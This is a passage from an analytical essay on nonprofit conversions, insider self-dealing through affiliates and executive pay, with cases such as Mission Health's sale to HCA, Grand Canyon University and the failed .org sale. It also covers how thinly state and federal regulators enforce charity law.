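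In the mid-1990s, Maryland's insurance commissioner had not planned to hold public hearings on a conversion of the state's Blue Cross plan until the Baltimore Sun drew attention to it. But in 2003, when the Blue Cross insurer CareFirst wanted to become for-profit, the legislature barred it from converting for five years and gave state officials unusual power over its board. Regulators in Delaware and Washington, D.C., where CareFirst's affiliates also had subscribers, were dismayed. Around the same time, Blue Cross plans in New Jersey and North Carolina dropped their own attempts to convert, in North Carolina's case after long deliberation by regulators.

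CareFirst is a rare case in which a state directly protected the promise about conduct. Elsewhere, officials mostly argued about the price and the foundation, and accepted that the insurer would end up with shareholders. But the legal scholar Evelyn Brody sees Maryland's law as part of a troubling trend in *Whose Public?*, a 2004 article that covers CareFirst and several similar disputes. She argues that a charity serves the people its founders and board chose to serve, and that its property does not belong to the state. In her view, officials who forget this start to favour local interests and put local business and political figures on charity boards.

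Her best example is New York, where the legislature let Empire Blue Cross convert on condition that 95 per cent of the proceeds went to the state. *The curious conversion of Empire Blue Cross* reports that the money subsidised health care institutions and repaid political obligations. The charitable assets could therefore end up outside charity without any insider taking a dollar. The model assumes that policing a conversion returns the value to its purpose, but at Empire the official policing the conversion also wanted the money.

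Brody also describes the sale of Health Midwest, the largest hospital system in the Kansas City area, to the for-profit chain HCA for $1.125 billion. The attorneys general of Missouri and Kansas both sued to remove the board for abandoning its charitable purpose, though Brody remarks that no politician really wanted to stop the sale. They settled in 2003 in return for two foundations, one in each state, under close official supervision. The foundations would receive about $520 million after expenses, less than half of the sale price.

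### The case for letting nonprofits convert

Frost gives the clearest defence of conversion, using the example of a medium-sized town with a nonprofit hospital whose board is public-spirited. The town needs a hospital, but a charity doesn't have to own it. A company that can run it more efficiently should be willing to pay more than the hospital is worth in the charity's hands. The board can then spend the money on things no company will provide, such as free clinics or prenatal care. The conversion swaps an operating business for an endowment, which may serve the town better.

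In December 1996 there were 81 of these conversion foundations, which held $9.3 billion, according to a speaker in *Structuring Health Insurance Markets*, a conference summary. By May 2003 Garigan counted 165, which held $16.4 billion. If they gave away 5 per cent of that a year, they would give about $820 million. Few donors create charities on this scale, and the money had previously been tied up in hospital wings and insurance reserves.

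The argument that nonprofits need to convert to raise capital is more doubtful. Selling shares would help an HMO that has just lost most of its reserves, as Health Net had. Hospitals often convert after years of weak finances, when they may otherwise have to close. But The American Prospect pointed out that nonprofit hospitals as a whole had built too much, which makes a general shortage of capital unlikely.

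Defenders of conversions can also question whether the nonprofits had been behaving much better than companies. Congress's investigative agency estimated that in three states about 57 per cent of nonprofit hospitals spent less on care for the poor than they would have paid in tax as ordinary companies. Garigan, who is generally worried by conversions, says that Blue Cross insurers in many states behaved almost exactly like their for-profit rivals. Where that is true, the nonprofit had stopped keeping its promise about conduct long before anyone proposed a sale, and the conversion at least produces a foundation.

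Frost says his argument depends on a fair price and on negotiators with the right incentives. A nonprofit has no shareholders to vote down a bad deal, and its board may include people who will work for the buyer. The price evidence from the 1980s suggests that deals often didn't meet these conditions. Deals came closer to meeting them after officials began insisting on shares and outside bids.

His argument also concerns only the promise about money. The hospital's patients, like the daughter who chose a nonprofit nursing home, may get little from the foundation. In 2001, 18 per cent of conversion foundations gave less than half of their grants to health, and two gave none.

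Whether patients are worse off depends on how the hospital behaves under its new owners, which is hard to measure. According to California's medical association, Kaiser, a nonprofit HMO, spent 96.8 per cent of its revenue on health care in 1995, while the newly converted Blue Cross of California spent 73 per cent. But Kaiser runs its own medical practices and Blue Cross was an insurer, so the two would probably have differed even if both had stayed nonprofit. It would be more useful to compare Blue Cross before and after its conversion.

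In *Hospital Ownership Conversions*, the economist Frank Sloan (2002) used discharge records from a national sample to study hospitals that changed hands. After a government or nonprofit hospital became for-profit, patients were no more likely to die in hospital, but rates of pneumonia complications went up. This evidence concerns the promise about conduct, and it fits the theory fairly well. Deaths are conspicuous, and any hospital has strong reasons to avoid them. A patient's risk of pneumonia depends partly on routine nursing, where an owner can save money without anyone noticing.

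Even so, the new owners may not be to blame, since a hospital that converts because it was failing might have got worse anyway. But new owners may also bring money and better managers to a hospital that was short of both, which would hide any harm from the switch to seeking profit.

### Do the conditions on a sale hold?

If the law does not prevent a sale, officials and boards can try to use a contract to preserve the nonprofit's conduct. The buyer promises to keep certain services going for a number of years, and someone gets the right to sue if the buyer breaks that promise. The sale of Mission Health, a nonprofit hospital system based in Asheville, North Carolina, has become a long test of whether such contracts work.

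HCA bought Mission in 2019 for $1.5 billion. North Carolina law gave the attorney general, Josh Stein, only a limited review. A charity selling most of its property had to give 30 days' notice, and he could ask for 30 more. Stein concluded that HCA was paying a fair market price, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Sues HCA* (2023). The sale benefited a new nonprofit, Dogwood Health Trust. There is little sign that anyone broke the promise about money.

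The promise about conduct was harder to write down. In August 2018 Mission's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, told HCA that his board cared about two things, the size of the foundation and whether the services at Mission Hospital would still be there in ten years. He wanted a general commitment that services would stay much as they were. HCA wanted a fixed list because it feared that somebody might later interpret vague duties too broadly. Paulus admitted that nobody could fully define what he wanted. He finally accepted the list, telling HCA that "if we don't trust one another, we shouldn't do the deal".

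This is an example of Hansmann's contract failure problem. When the hospital is sold, its board has to write the contract that patients could not write themselves, but it cannot write it either.

The final agreement barred HCA from discontinuing "the provision of" the listed services for ten years. These included cancer care, and emergency and trauma care broadly in line with the hospital's existing programme. The attorney general's office won some improvements, including an extension of HCA's promise for Mission's smaller local hospitals from five years to ten and a more specific list of what those hospitals had to offer. The office left the clause on the main hospital unchanged.

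The office knew about the weakness. During the review, one of its lawyers wrote to colleagues that Mission's board believed HCA had agreed to keep services at current levels, adding, "That's not what the APA [purchase agreement] says." Becker's Hospital Review later reported that another internal document contained "great concerns" about how Mission had chosen HCA. Stein nonetheless told the parties in January 2019 that he did not object.

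In December 2023 he sued, alleging that HCA had let the emergency department deteriorate through short staffing. He also alleged that the hospital no longer had medical oncologists to monitor patients' first chemotherapy treatments and no longer offered complex treatment to adults with blood cancers. State and federal inspectors recorded 14 incidents of patient death or endangerment in 2023, according to Mountain Xpress, a local newspaper. They placed the hospital in "immediate jeopardy", the most severe federal sanction, and later lifted it.

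HCA denied breaking the agreement. It had reported to the attorney general each year that it was meeting its commitments, and on the day of the lawsuit it told the radio station WHQR that the independent monitor had recently confirmed this. Its lawyers argued that the contract was "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required" (Jones, *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care*). On that reading, an emergency department with far too few nurses satisfies the contract as long as it stays open. A monitor who checks only whether the listed services are offered could therefore approve a hospital that inspectors consider dangerous.

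In July 2026, Judge Julianna Earp of the N.C. Business Court ruled on part of the dispute in an *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude*. Jeff Jackson, by then the attorney general, argued that HCA had to keep the listed services at or above their 2019 levels, and that a service so poor that patients cannot use it has in effect ended. HCA argued that a service ends only when it is completely eliminated. The judge found both readings reasonable and left the question for trial.

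Earp did reject another of HCA's defences, its argument that it had to supply only the building, equipment and staff, and that doctors could then decide whether to treat anyone. She held that HCA must make the services available to patients. This helps the attorney general with complaints that the hospital lacks the right doctors.

The parties have also disagreed about what the list covers. A draft from July 2018 included "hematology/oncology" (hematology is the branch of medicine that deals with blood), but the final version has only "oncology services". HCA says that the negotiators deliberately took blood cancers out, while the attorney general says that cancer care obviously includes them. A more detailed list makes it easier for a court to enforce the commitments on it, but also makes it easier for the buyer to argue that it never promised anything left off.

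Dogwood has the first right to enforce the promises about services. If the attorney general thinks Dogwood has failed to act, he must notify it and wait up to 40 days before suing on its behalf. HCA has argued that he cannot now insist on his reading of the contract, because his office understood it differently when it approved the sale. Earp did not accept this argument before trial, but she left it open, partly because the attorney general's power to enforce the agreement comes from the contract and not from his public office. An attorney general who relies on a contract can therefore face defences that would rarely work against the state in its ordinary role.

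The judge set no trial date in July. North Carolina Health News reported in *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state’s authority to enforce purchase* that by late October HCA was disputing the state's authority to enforce the agreement. State senator Julie Mayfield called this "grasping at straws". The delay favours HCA because the ten-year promise expires in early 2029, and nearly eight years have passed without a ruling on what it means. After 2029, a looser version will let HCA stop a service if the hospital lacks the qualified staff to provide it.

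A simpler promise in the same deal has fared better. HCA agreed to keep Mission's hospitals open for ten years, including Transylvania Regional, one of the smaller ones. Local governments later brought an antitrust case against HCA and Mission. According to Healthcare Dive, the companies agreed in the settlement to keep Transylvania Regional open for three more years, until at least 2032, and to put $1 million into a fund for patients with low and moderate incomes. Anyone can see whether a hospital has closed, so there is little room for legal dispute. The local governments also had their own grounds for suing, so they did not have to wait for Dogwood or the attorney general to act. But an open hospital can still be short of nurses, and the commitment will expire, while the charitable purpose it replaced had no end date.

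## Can insiders benefit without converting the nonprofit?

Insiders can draw money out of a nonprofit a little at a time, through their own pay or through a company that trades with it. The insider share, k, goes up while the nonprofit keeps its charter, its board and its tax exemption. The sale of a hospital system, by contrast, is a single, visible event, and the attorney general usually hears about it beforehand.

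### Buying from a company that an insider owns

A nonprofit may buy, rent or borrow from an insider's company, or hire it to provide services, as long as the price is fair. Hansmann points out that a nonprofit may pay insiders a reasonable amount for capital as well as for labour, so a founder can lend to his own charity and collect interest. The nonprofit loses value when the price is unfair, for instance when it pays an insider too much rent or sells him a building for too little. In a joint venture, which the nonprofit owns together with investors, it loses value if the investors' share of the profits is larger than their share of the contributions.

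Suppose the founder of the nonprofit nursing home also owns a company that does its laundry, cleaning and bookkeeping. Other firms would charge $150,000 a year, but his company charges $250,000. The extra $100,000 reaches him in cash as the company's profit. If it had stayed in the home, it would have been worth only $40,000 to him in perquisites. The home records the extra $100,000 as a cost, so it looks less profitable than it is.

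The contract can also change how he treats residents. Suppose he can raise the company's fee to capture half of whatever the home saves. Cutting the $100,000 night shift then gets him $50,000 in cash through the fee and perquisites worth $20,000 from the rest. The $70,000 total exceeds the $60,000 that guilt and damage to his reputation cost him, so he cuts the shift. An even chance of an unpoliced conversion had the same effect in the earlier example, but here the home stays a nonprofit.

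A board that asks for other bids should notice a price two-thirds above the market, but it could easily miss an overcharge of 10 per cent, especially if the company bundles a dozen services that no rival sells together. Much depends on whether anyone on the board will argue with the founder. Brakman Reiser thinks the law should require every charity to be governed by a group rather than one person, and finds that current law largely lacks this principle. But a group can check the founder only if its members don't owe their seats to the founder.

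### Keeping control of a joint venture

Joint ventures raise a question of control as well as price, because investors will want a say in running the business. Under Revenue Ruling 98-15, which the IRS issued in 1998, a charity that puts its whole hospital into a joint venture keeps its tax exemption only if the venture serves the charitable purpose and the charity has enough control to put that purpose ahead of profit.

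The ruling describes two hypothetical hospitals. The charity stays exempt in the first, where it appoints three of the venture's five board members, the founding documents put the community's health ahead of profit, and an unrelated firm manages the hospital on ordinary terms. It loses its exemption in the second, where the charity and the investor appoint three members each, the documents contain no such priority, and the investor's subsidiary manages the hospital. A 2004 ruling is more lenient toward ventures that make up only a small part of a charity's activities. In its example, a university and a company split the board seats of a venture that offers video courses for teachers, but the university keeps sole control over what the courses teach.

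Real cases can fall between these examples. St. David's, a charity in Austin, Texas, put its hospitals into a partnership with HCA, the company that later bought Mission. St. David's appointed half the board, and an HCA subsidiary managed the hospitals. The IRS revoked the charity's exemption. In 2003 a federal appeals court agreed that a charity should lose its exemption if it cedes control to a for-profit partner, but could not tell from the evidence whether St. David's had done so. The following year, a jury decided that St. David's had not ceded control.

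The rule also doesn't limit what the investors may earn. A charity can keep firm control of a joint venture while its partners make very large profits on their share.

### Colleges that kept paying their former owners

American colleges provide some of the best evidence on affiliates, because dozens of them have converted from for-profit to nonprofit. An owner who sells a college to a nonprofit and goes on running it can keep receiving money as its lender, landlord or supplier. Some colleges convert in the hope of benefiting from the public's trust in nonprofits, which makes imitating them profitable. Nonprofit colleges are also exempt from the rule that for-profit colleges must get at least 10 per cent of their revenue from sources other than federal student aid.

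The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, identified 59 such changes between January 2011 and August 2020. In 17 of the 57 cases with enough information, former owners or officials of the college were also insiders at the nonprofit that took it over, according to GAO's *IRS and Education Could Better Address Risks Associated with Some For-Profit College Conversions* (2020). Those 17 colleges received nearly $1.8 billion of the $2.3 billion in federal student aid that went to the whole group in the 2018–19 award year.

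GAO chose five of the 17 for closer review because they seemed risky. All five kept a president or chief executive who had owned part of the old company, and all five borrowed the purchase price from the seller. Former owners also rented property to two of the colleges and sold goods or services to three.

Under an unusual condition in one of the five loans, the college's payments to its president, who was its former owner, were to equal whatever cash it had available. College officials told GAO that he could collect only after the college had set aside certain reserves, and that it had not yet repaid any principal. Even so, a right to whatever cash is left over is very close to an owner's claim on profits. The main difference is that the right ends once the college has repaid the loan.

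These deals left the colleges looking financially weaker. The Department of Education gives each college a yearly score for financial health. Of the 16 colleges with insiders for which GAO had scores, all passed in the year before the sale and 15 failed in the year of the sale. Scores mostly improved at the colleges without insiders, where 36 of 40 failed beforehand and 26 passed afterwards.

Part of this gap arises because the Department's score ignores intangible assets, such as a brand name and relationships with students. Four of the five colleges GAO studied had borrowed mainly to buy such assets. Officials at three of the four said ignoring them was unfair, and they have a point, since a well-known name does bring in students. But intangible assets are hard to value, which makes it easier to overpay for them. One college that had bought almost only intangible assets later recorded a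 large loss on them and partly blamed a worse regulatory outlook.

Keeping insiders out did not guarantee a good result for students either. Most of the colleges without insiders came from two large chains that were close to bankruptcy. One nonprofit bought 20 of these colleges, and 17 eventually closed. Another bought 13, and nine closed. Because the chains were already in financial trouble, comparing colleges with and without insiders does not isolate the effect of insider involvement.

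GAO did not audit any college to find out whether insiders had taken too much. The five colleges reported sensible precautions, including independent valuations and keeping people with a conflict of interest out of the negotiations. Two later replaced the former owners' loans with loans from unrelated lenders, and in two other cases the former owners reduced what the college owed. GAO's evidence shows that insiders had many opportunities to overcharge, but not how often they did so.

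The IRS did not always check the price before approving a nonprofit that planned to buy a college from insiders. GAO examined 11 applications for tax exemption that disclosed such a plan, and the IRS had approved two of them without seeing a purchase price or an appraisal. Its officials thought it enough that the applicants had promised to get appraisals later and to pay no more than a fair price.

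### Grand Canyon University

Grand Canyon University, a Christian university in Phoenix, shows how much of a nonprofit's income can go to one company. It was a nonprofit from 1949 until 2004, when it sold itself to investors to avoid bankruptcy. It then grew quickly under a listed company, Grand Canyon Education. The federal appeals court decision *Grand Canyon University v. Cardona* (Ninth Circuit, 2024) describes how it became a nonprofit again.

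In July 2018 a new nonprofit bought the university from the company for about $853 million. The company lent it the entire price and secured the loan against essentially all the nonprofit's property. The nonprofit also hired the company for 15 years to provide services such as marketing, accounting and human resources, in return for 60 per cent of the university's adjusted gross revenue. The nonprofit could end the contract after seven years. If it stayed the full term and then chose not to renew, it owed the company a fee equal to about six months' payments. Brian Mueller was both the university's president and the company's chief executive.

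In 2019 the Department of Education refused to treat the university as a nonprofit. It calculated that about 95 per cent of the university's revenue would go to the company once loan payments were included. Higher Ed Dive reports that the department also alleged the company was collecting 60 per cent of tuition and fee revenue for providing only 28 per cent of the services the university needed. The university said the 28 per cent figure rested on faulty calculations.

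A share of revenue creates different incentives from the nursing home's laundry contract. If a student pays $10,000, the company gets $6,000, and the university must cover its remaining costs and loan payments from the other $4,000. The company gains from every extra student and every rise in tuition, even if the university loses money.

The university proposed a revised contract. The company would give up control over curriculum services and faculty operations, and would no longer share in revenue from activities it was not involved in. Instead, it would take 66.8 per cent of tuition and fees. The Department refused again in January 2021.

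The Ninth Circuit set aside both refusals in November 2024 because the Department had used the wrong test. It did not find that the price was fair. The Department had applied tax law's requirement that a charity operate exclusively for charitable purposes. The student aid law requires only that a nonprofit own and operate the university, and that none of its net earnings go to private individuals. The Department had looked at where the university's revenue went, but a university can pay most of its revenue to a supplier without giving away any net earnings, provided the services are worth the money.

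The court sent the case back, and in December 2025 the Department recognised the university as a nonprofit. A spokeswoman told The Washington Times (2025) that officials had applied the new standard and reviewed new evidence from the university. Her statement did not mention the price of the services.

The university's other disputes with federal agencies also ended in its favour. The IRS finished a four-year audit in May 2025 and reaffirmed the university's tax exemption, according to Grand Canyon University's *Department of Education officially recognizes nonprofit status of GCU* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, had accused the company and Mueller of organising the nonprofit to serve their own interests. A judge dismissed the university from that case because the FTC has no authority over nonprofits, as *FTC lacks jurisdiction over nonprofits,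 even sham ones, court rules* (2024) explains. The FTC dropped the rest of the case in August 2025. *Statement of Chairman Ferguson* attributes that decision to a duty to spend taxpayers' money well.

Some evidence suggests that the fee is not inflated. Grand Canyon Education told investors that the universities it serves with accelerated nursing programmes generally pay it a higher share of their revenue than Grand Canyon University does. Those universities have their own presidents, so their contracts are a useful comparison. The comparison is imperfect because the company also builds the classrooms and laboratories where partner universities teach health care students, which would justify a higher share.

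Grand Canyon Education still depends almost entirely on the university. At the end of 2025 it served about 136,200 students, of whom 131,800 were Grand Canyon University's, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Shares held by outside investors were worth about $5.2 billion in the middle of that year, six times what the nonprofit had paid for the university. Investors therefore still profit from the university's growth, although the university has no shareholders. This does not show that the university overpays the company, since a good supplier can be worth a lot.

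Department guidance from 2011 lets a college pay a recruiter a share of tuition if the recruiter also provides other services and is an "unaffiliated third party". Grand Canyon Education says its contracts closely follow this model. It seems a stretch to call the company unaffiliated when its chief executive, Mueller, is also the university's president. He still led the university in October 2026 (Sanchez, 2026, *Grand Canyon U Moves Toward Opening Christian Law School*). The 2018 contract limited his part in overseeing the university's dealings with the company. The university could have left the contract from July 2025, but a president who also runs the supplier has little reason to suggest leaving.

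### The attempted sale of .org

A nonprofit can also sell a subsidiary without converting itself. The Internet Society, a nonprofit, owns another nonprofit, the Public Interest Registry, which runs the registry of web addresses ending in .org. Many of the more than 10 million addresses belong to charities. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the Public Interest Registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.13 billion, according to *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout* (Murphy, 2020). Under the deal, the Public Interest Registry would become a for-profit company.

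The Internet Society had a good financial reason to sell. It would receive an endowment of $1 billion, according to the *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. The registry had given the Internet Society about $48 million in 2018. Spending 5 per cent of the endowment a year would give it $50 million, roughly the same income, and it would not depend on one business. For the buyers, $48 million a year is a return of just over 4 per cent on the $1.13 billion price, so they presumably expected the registry to grow, cut its costs or charge more.

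The registry's customers were worried about prices, censorship and the use of their data. Ethos and the registry offered to limit price increases until June 2027 and to create a council that could veto changes to the policies on censorship and data. But the registry's board would approve the council's members, and ICANN would have to enforce the promises. The registry had looked after its users for nearly 20 years as part of its purpose, and ICANN saw no reason to take over that task so that a buyer could have the corporate structure it preferred.

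ICANN also objected to a $360 million loan that would help finance the deal and that the registry would have to repay. It concluded that the loan would benefit the Internet Society and the investors, but not the registry or its users. Like the colleges' loans, this one relied on the future income of the organisation being bought to pay for the purchase.

On 30 April 2020 ICANN refused its consent, and the sale failed. ICANN could block the sale only because its contracts with the registry required its approval for a change of control, and it could not withhold that approval unreasonably. California's attorney general had urged it to refuse two weeks earlier. His office supervises ICANN, a California nonprofit, and he threatened to take whatever action was needed. The registry was a Pennsylvania corporation, and that state's attorney general had not finished reviewing the deal. Few nonprofits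 have a contract partner that can veto their sale, let alone one that a second attorney general can pressure.

Ethos called the refusal a dangerous precedent. A fairer complaint might be that nobody compared the sale's benefits with its harm. ICANN treated the $1 billion endowment as outside its remit, so it never asked whether the good the Internet Society could do with the money would outweigh the harm to .org users. ICANN did not cite any payment to the Internet Society's insiders as a reason for refusing. The sale might have kept the promise about money, but the dispute was mostly over the one about conduct.

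### What counts as reasonable pay?

Insiders don't need a separate company to benefit if the nonprofit will pay them more. Under tax law, whether their pay is reasonable depends on what similar organisations would ordinarily pay for similar work. The test covers the whole package, including bonuses, pensions and most benefits.

Under federal regulations, the IRS must presume that an insider's pay is reasonable if directors with no stake in the decision approved it in advance, relied on figures for comparable jobs, and recorded their reasons at the time. To overcome that presumption, the IRS must find enough evidence to discredit the comparison. A charity with gross receipts below $1 million a year needs figures from only three similar organisations.

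The comparable jobs can be at for-profit companies. This makes some sense, since a nonprofit hospital may compete with HCA for the same managers. But it lets companies that reward managers for making profits help set the standard for nonprofit pay.

Comparing salaries across charities can also push pay up. Suppose three similar charities pay their chief executives $400,000, $500,000 and $600,000. If the board that pays least raises its salary to $500,000, the average rises from $500,000 to about $533,000. The next board to compare salaries will see a higher average, even though nobody's job has changed.

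If the pay is excessive, the insider owes the penalty tax on excess benefits, and directors who knowingly approved it owe 10 per cent of the excess, up to $20,000 for each transaction. The insider's tax does not apply to fixed payments in the first contract of someone who previously had no influence over the charity, because such a person presumably bargained as an outsider. A board can therefore promise a new chief executive an extravagant fixed salary without incurring the tax, although the directors still have duties under state law.

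Since 2018 nonprofits have owed a separate tax of 21 per cent on any pay above $1 million a year to a covered employee, however reasonable that pay is. The tax excludes pay for providing medical care but counts pay from organisations under common control. It originally covered an organisation's five highest-paid employees and anyone who had been among them in an earlier year. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 extended it to all employees for tax years beginning after 2025.

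Suppose a university pays eight coaches and administrators $2 million each. If the old rule covered only five of them, the university would have owed $1.05 million in tax. It now owes $1.68 million. The university pays this tax, not the employees. The tax may discourage high salaries, but a charity whose board pays them anyway has even less to spend on its purpose.

### Does high pay empty the rule?

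In the model, paying a nonprofit's managers millions of dollars does not in itself weaken the rule on profits, because a manager's daily decisions depend on how much more he gets when the surplus grows, not on how much he earns overall. The nursing home's manager receives a fixed salary whether or not he staffs the night shift, so k would be 0.4 at a salary of $100,000 or $1 million.

Unlike a fixed salary, a bonus can give the manager a reason to cut the night shift. If he gets a third of any surplus, the cut brings him a bonus of about $33,000 and perquisites worth about $27,000 from the rest of the money, which together equal his personal cost of $60,000. With any larger share, he will cut the shift. A modest salary with a large share of the surplus can therefore do more harm to residents than a very generous fixed salary.

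Even a fixed salary can rise over time. Boards usually set pay by comparison with organisations of similar size, so a manager who doubles the home's revenue can ask for what the managers of larger homes earn. This rewards growth whether or not it is good for residents. High salaries also make the nonprofit form a weaker signal, because they attract people who mainly want money. But a well-paid manager has more to lose if he is caught cheating.

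Donors seem to restrain pay somewhat. In *Nonprofit Executive Pay as an Agency Problem* (2014), the law professors Brian Galle and David Walker studied the pay of private college presidents from 1999 to 2007. Presidents earned less at colleges that got more of their revenue from donations, and higher pay tended to precede lower donations. Galle and Walker took this as a sign that colleges hold pay down partly because they fear angering donors. But colleges that rely on donations may also attract presidents who care less about money.

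The accounting researchers Steven Balsam and Erica Harris found in *The Impact of CEO Compensation on Nonprofit Donations* (2014) that donors gave less after the press reported high executive pay. The risk of losing donations will restrain pay least at nonprofits that depend on fees. A patient choosing a hospital is unlikely to look up its chief executive's salary, and most of Grand Canyon's income comes from tuition.

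Shares in a for-profit affiliate, such as the stakes that OpenAI's staff hold in its for-profit arm, come much closer to ownership. Suppose a nonprofit's chief executive receives 1 per cent of an affiliate worth $100 million. The board could defend this $1 million stake as ordinary pay. If the affiliate grows to $10 billion, the stake is worth $100 million. The board could not justify paying that much by comparing it with other salaries, but it never has to approve the amount, because it granted the shares when they were worth $1 million.

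Shares also let a manager collect many years of savings at once. Suppose an affiliate runs the nursing home and investors value it at 20 times its annual profit. Cutting a night shift that costs $100,000 a year adds $2 million to the affiliate's value. A manager with 5 per cent of the shares gains $100,000, well over the $60,000 a year that cutting the shift costs him personally. He may also be able to sell before the families find out about the cut.

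## How often is the rule enforced, and by whom?

An overpriced contract or an excessive bonus looks like any other expense in a nonprofit's accounts, so somebody has to read the accounts and ask what the money bought. Recovering the money then requires someone who has the right to sue and is willing to do so. In the United States, this work falls mainly to the state attorneys general and the IRS, which have few staff for it.

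### The state offices

The first systematic study of the state offices was *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016), from Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute, a research organisation. The researchers read the charity laws of 56 states and territories, surveyed the 61 offices that oversee charities there, and interviewed officials at 39 of them. They collected the data in 2013 and 2014, and 92 per cent of the offices answered the survey.

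The offices reported about 355 staff in 48 jurisdictions, including accountants, investigators and support staff as well as lawyers. The table gives full-time equivalents, so two half-time lawyers count as one.

| Staff working on charities | Number of jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 | 15 |
| 1 to 2.9 | 10 |
| 3 to 4.9 | 7 |
| 5 to 9.9 | 7 |
| 10 or more | 9 |

These people oversee about a million charities, or roughly 2,800 each, and many of these staff also have other duties. The recession that began in 2008 does not explain the low staffing, since just over half of the offices had kept the same number of staff since then and almost a third had added some. Lott and colleagues remark that staffing could hardly have fallen much lower.

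The number of charities has since grown faster than the state offices that oversee them. In *Charitable Oversight* (2025), Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, who are state and federal regulators, report that state resources have stayed largely flat. Between 2020 and 2023, the IRS granted exemption to more than 300,000 new charities. If the states still employ about 355 people for this work, that is about 845 new charities per employee.

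Hansmann similarly wrote in 1981 that attorneys general commonly assigned few or no staff to nonprofits. The handful of states that made an organised effort mostly watched charitable trusts, although most nonprofits of any size were corporations. Reformers had been trying to strengthen the offices for forty years, with little success. He thought the law might be partly responsible, because it set such low and vague standards for nonprofit directors that officials saw little point in pursuing anything except blatant fraud.

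Officials now have much better information than when Hansmann found no effective system of financial reporting in any state. By the time of the Columbia and Urban Institute survey, three-fifths of the jurisdictions required charities to register, and 22 states required audited accounts, usually only from charities above a certain size. But registration laws commonly exempt hospitals, educational institutions and religious bodies, so an attorney general may receive no routine filings from an unregistered nonprofit hospital despite having authority over it. Staff also have to read the filings that do arrive, and only one in five of the smallest offices kept a database.

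An attorney general has to hear about a bad transaction in time to stop it. Of the 44 attorney general's offices whose rules Lott and colleagues reviewed, 43 per cent had a right to be notified of mergers and 36 per cent of asset sales, though some states have separate rules for hospitals. Only 14 per cent had a right to be told when a charity amended its articles of incorporation, the founding document that states its purpose. The attorney general won *Queen of Angels* largely because that document described a hospital. In most states, a board could rewrite such a description without telling the attorney general, although a court might still require earlier gifts to be used for the old purpose.

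### Letters, phone calls and lawsuits

Nearly all the offices in the survey (98 per cent) wrote to charities about suspected violations. Most also negotiated settlements (88 per cent), resolved problems informally (85 per cent), imposed fines (80 per cent) and sought injunctions (79 per cent). About half had obtained court orders to dissolve a charity.

These figures may overstate how active the offices are, because they show how many offices use each tool, not how often they use it. An office that sought one injunction in five years counts the same as one that sought ten a year. The researchers did not count cases, and many offices could not easily have supplied the numbers, since only about half tracked their own enforcement actions.

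When interviewers asked what the offices worked on most, 62 per cent of officials named fundraising abuses, such as a paid solicitor lying to donors. Only 36 per cent named governance, which covers boards that let a director enrich himself or that overpay the chief executive. One reason may be that in 14 jurisdictions the staff belong to the consumer protection division, and lying to donors is much like lying to customers. A manager who quietly overcharges his own charity may never prompt a complaint, because he doesn't lie directly to donors.

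Regulators object to measuring enforcement by counting lawsuits. In *The Shifting Boundaries of Nonprofit Regulation and Enforcement*, an interview about her long experience with state charity officials, Lott (2016) explains that these officials mostly rely on letters and phone calls, partly because they usually want the charity to survive. News of an investigation can drive donors away from a charity whose board has merely been careless, which hurts the people it serves. A phone call also costs the state almost nothing. Lott was sure that every jurisdiction was doing something, but conceded that nobody knew how much. Brody, who is far more critical of attorneys general, agrees that much and perhaps most of their work on charities never reaches a court decision.

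Regulators can address many problems by teaching board members their duties. Atkins and colleagues describe small charities, such as youth sports clubs, that lose money to embezzlers because the other board members don't know their duties. Ohio's attorney general offers an online course for them. Any nonprofit that gets money from the office must show that at least half of its board has completed the course, and the office also uses the course to settle complaints without going to court. A short course can do a lot for boards like these, but it will do much less to stop a founder who knows the rules and has hired good lawyers to work around them.

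Formal cases are slow even when the facts are clear. All fifty states, the District of Columbia and the FTC joined a case against a group of fraudulent cancer charities. Lott says there was no grey area, yet the case took four years, partly because the states had only rudimentary ways to share evidence. An office with two lawyers will be reluctant to spend years on a less clear-cut case, such as one arguing that a management fee was 10 per cent too high.

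### Federal audits

The IRS has audited only a small share of public charities. After Congress tightened the rules for private foundations in 1969, the IRS set out to audit every foundation at least once every five years, and by 1974 it had audited nearly all of them. Hansmann reports that over the same period it audited only 9,000 of the 80,000 public charities that filed returns, or about 2 per cent a year.

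Today the audit rate is even lower, at less than 1 per cent of tax-exempt organisations a year, according to Atkins and colleagues. The two figures cover slightly different groups, but an ordinary charity's chance of an audit has probably fallen by more than half since the early 1970s.

Recent reports seem to show opposite trends, but they compare 2025 with different years. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (2026), which oversees the IRS, found that the IRS completed 15 per cent fewer examinations of exempt organisations in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2021. The IRS also revoked fewer exemptions and carried out fewer compliance checks, which are lighter reviews. The inspector general attributed most of the decline to changes in the workforce and in how the IRS used its resources. *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026), an analysis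 by the law firm Fox Rothschild, counted almost 13 per cent more examinations in 2025 than in 2024.

Both are right. Fox Rothschild gives the yearly change in examinations since 2016, for a category that also includes retirement plans, government entities and tax-exempt bonds. Compounded, these changes amount to a fall of about 13 per cent between 2021 and 2025, close to the inspector general's figure, because the final year's increase recovered only part of the earlier losses. Since 2016, examinations have fallen by more than half.

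The increase may not last, since the inspector general expects staff losses to affect the division's future work. Fox Rothschild connects the increase to the administration's publicly announced goals. Young (2026), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations and the IRS*, reports that penalties also rose, and mentions the administration's conflict with Harvard as part of the same wave of scrutiny. If the IRS picks organisations because of their politics, a manager at an uncontroversial hospital has little reason to fear an audit for overpaying himself.

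The IRS also checks charities less when they apply. Since 2014 small charities have been able to apply for exemption on a short form, and in 2022 the inspector general judged that the form contained too little information for a proper decision. This weakens nonprofit status as a signal, because an imitator can now get it by filling in a few pages. States then have to oversee these charities with little help. Most states refer cases to the IRS, but Lott describes the flow of information as one-way.

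### What would deter an insider?

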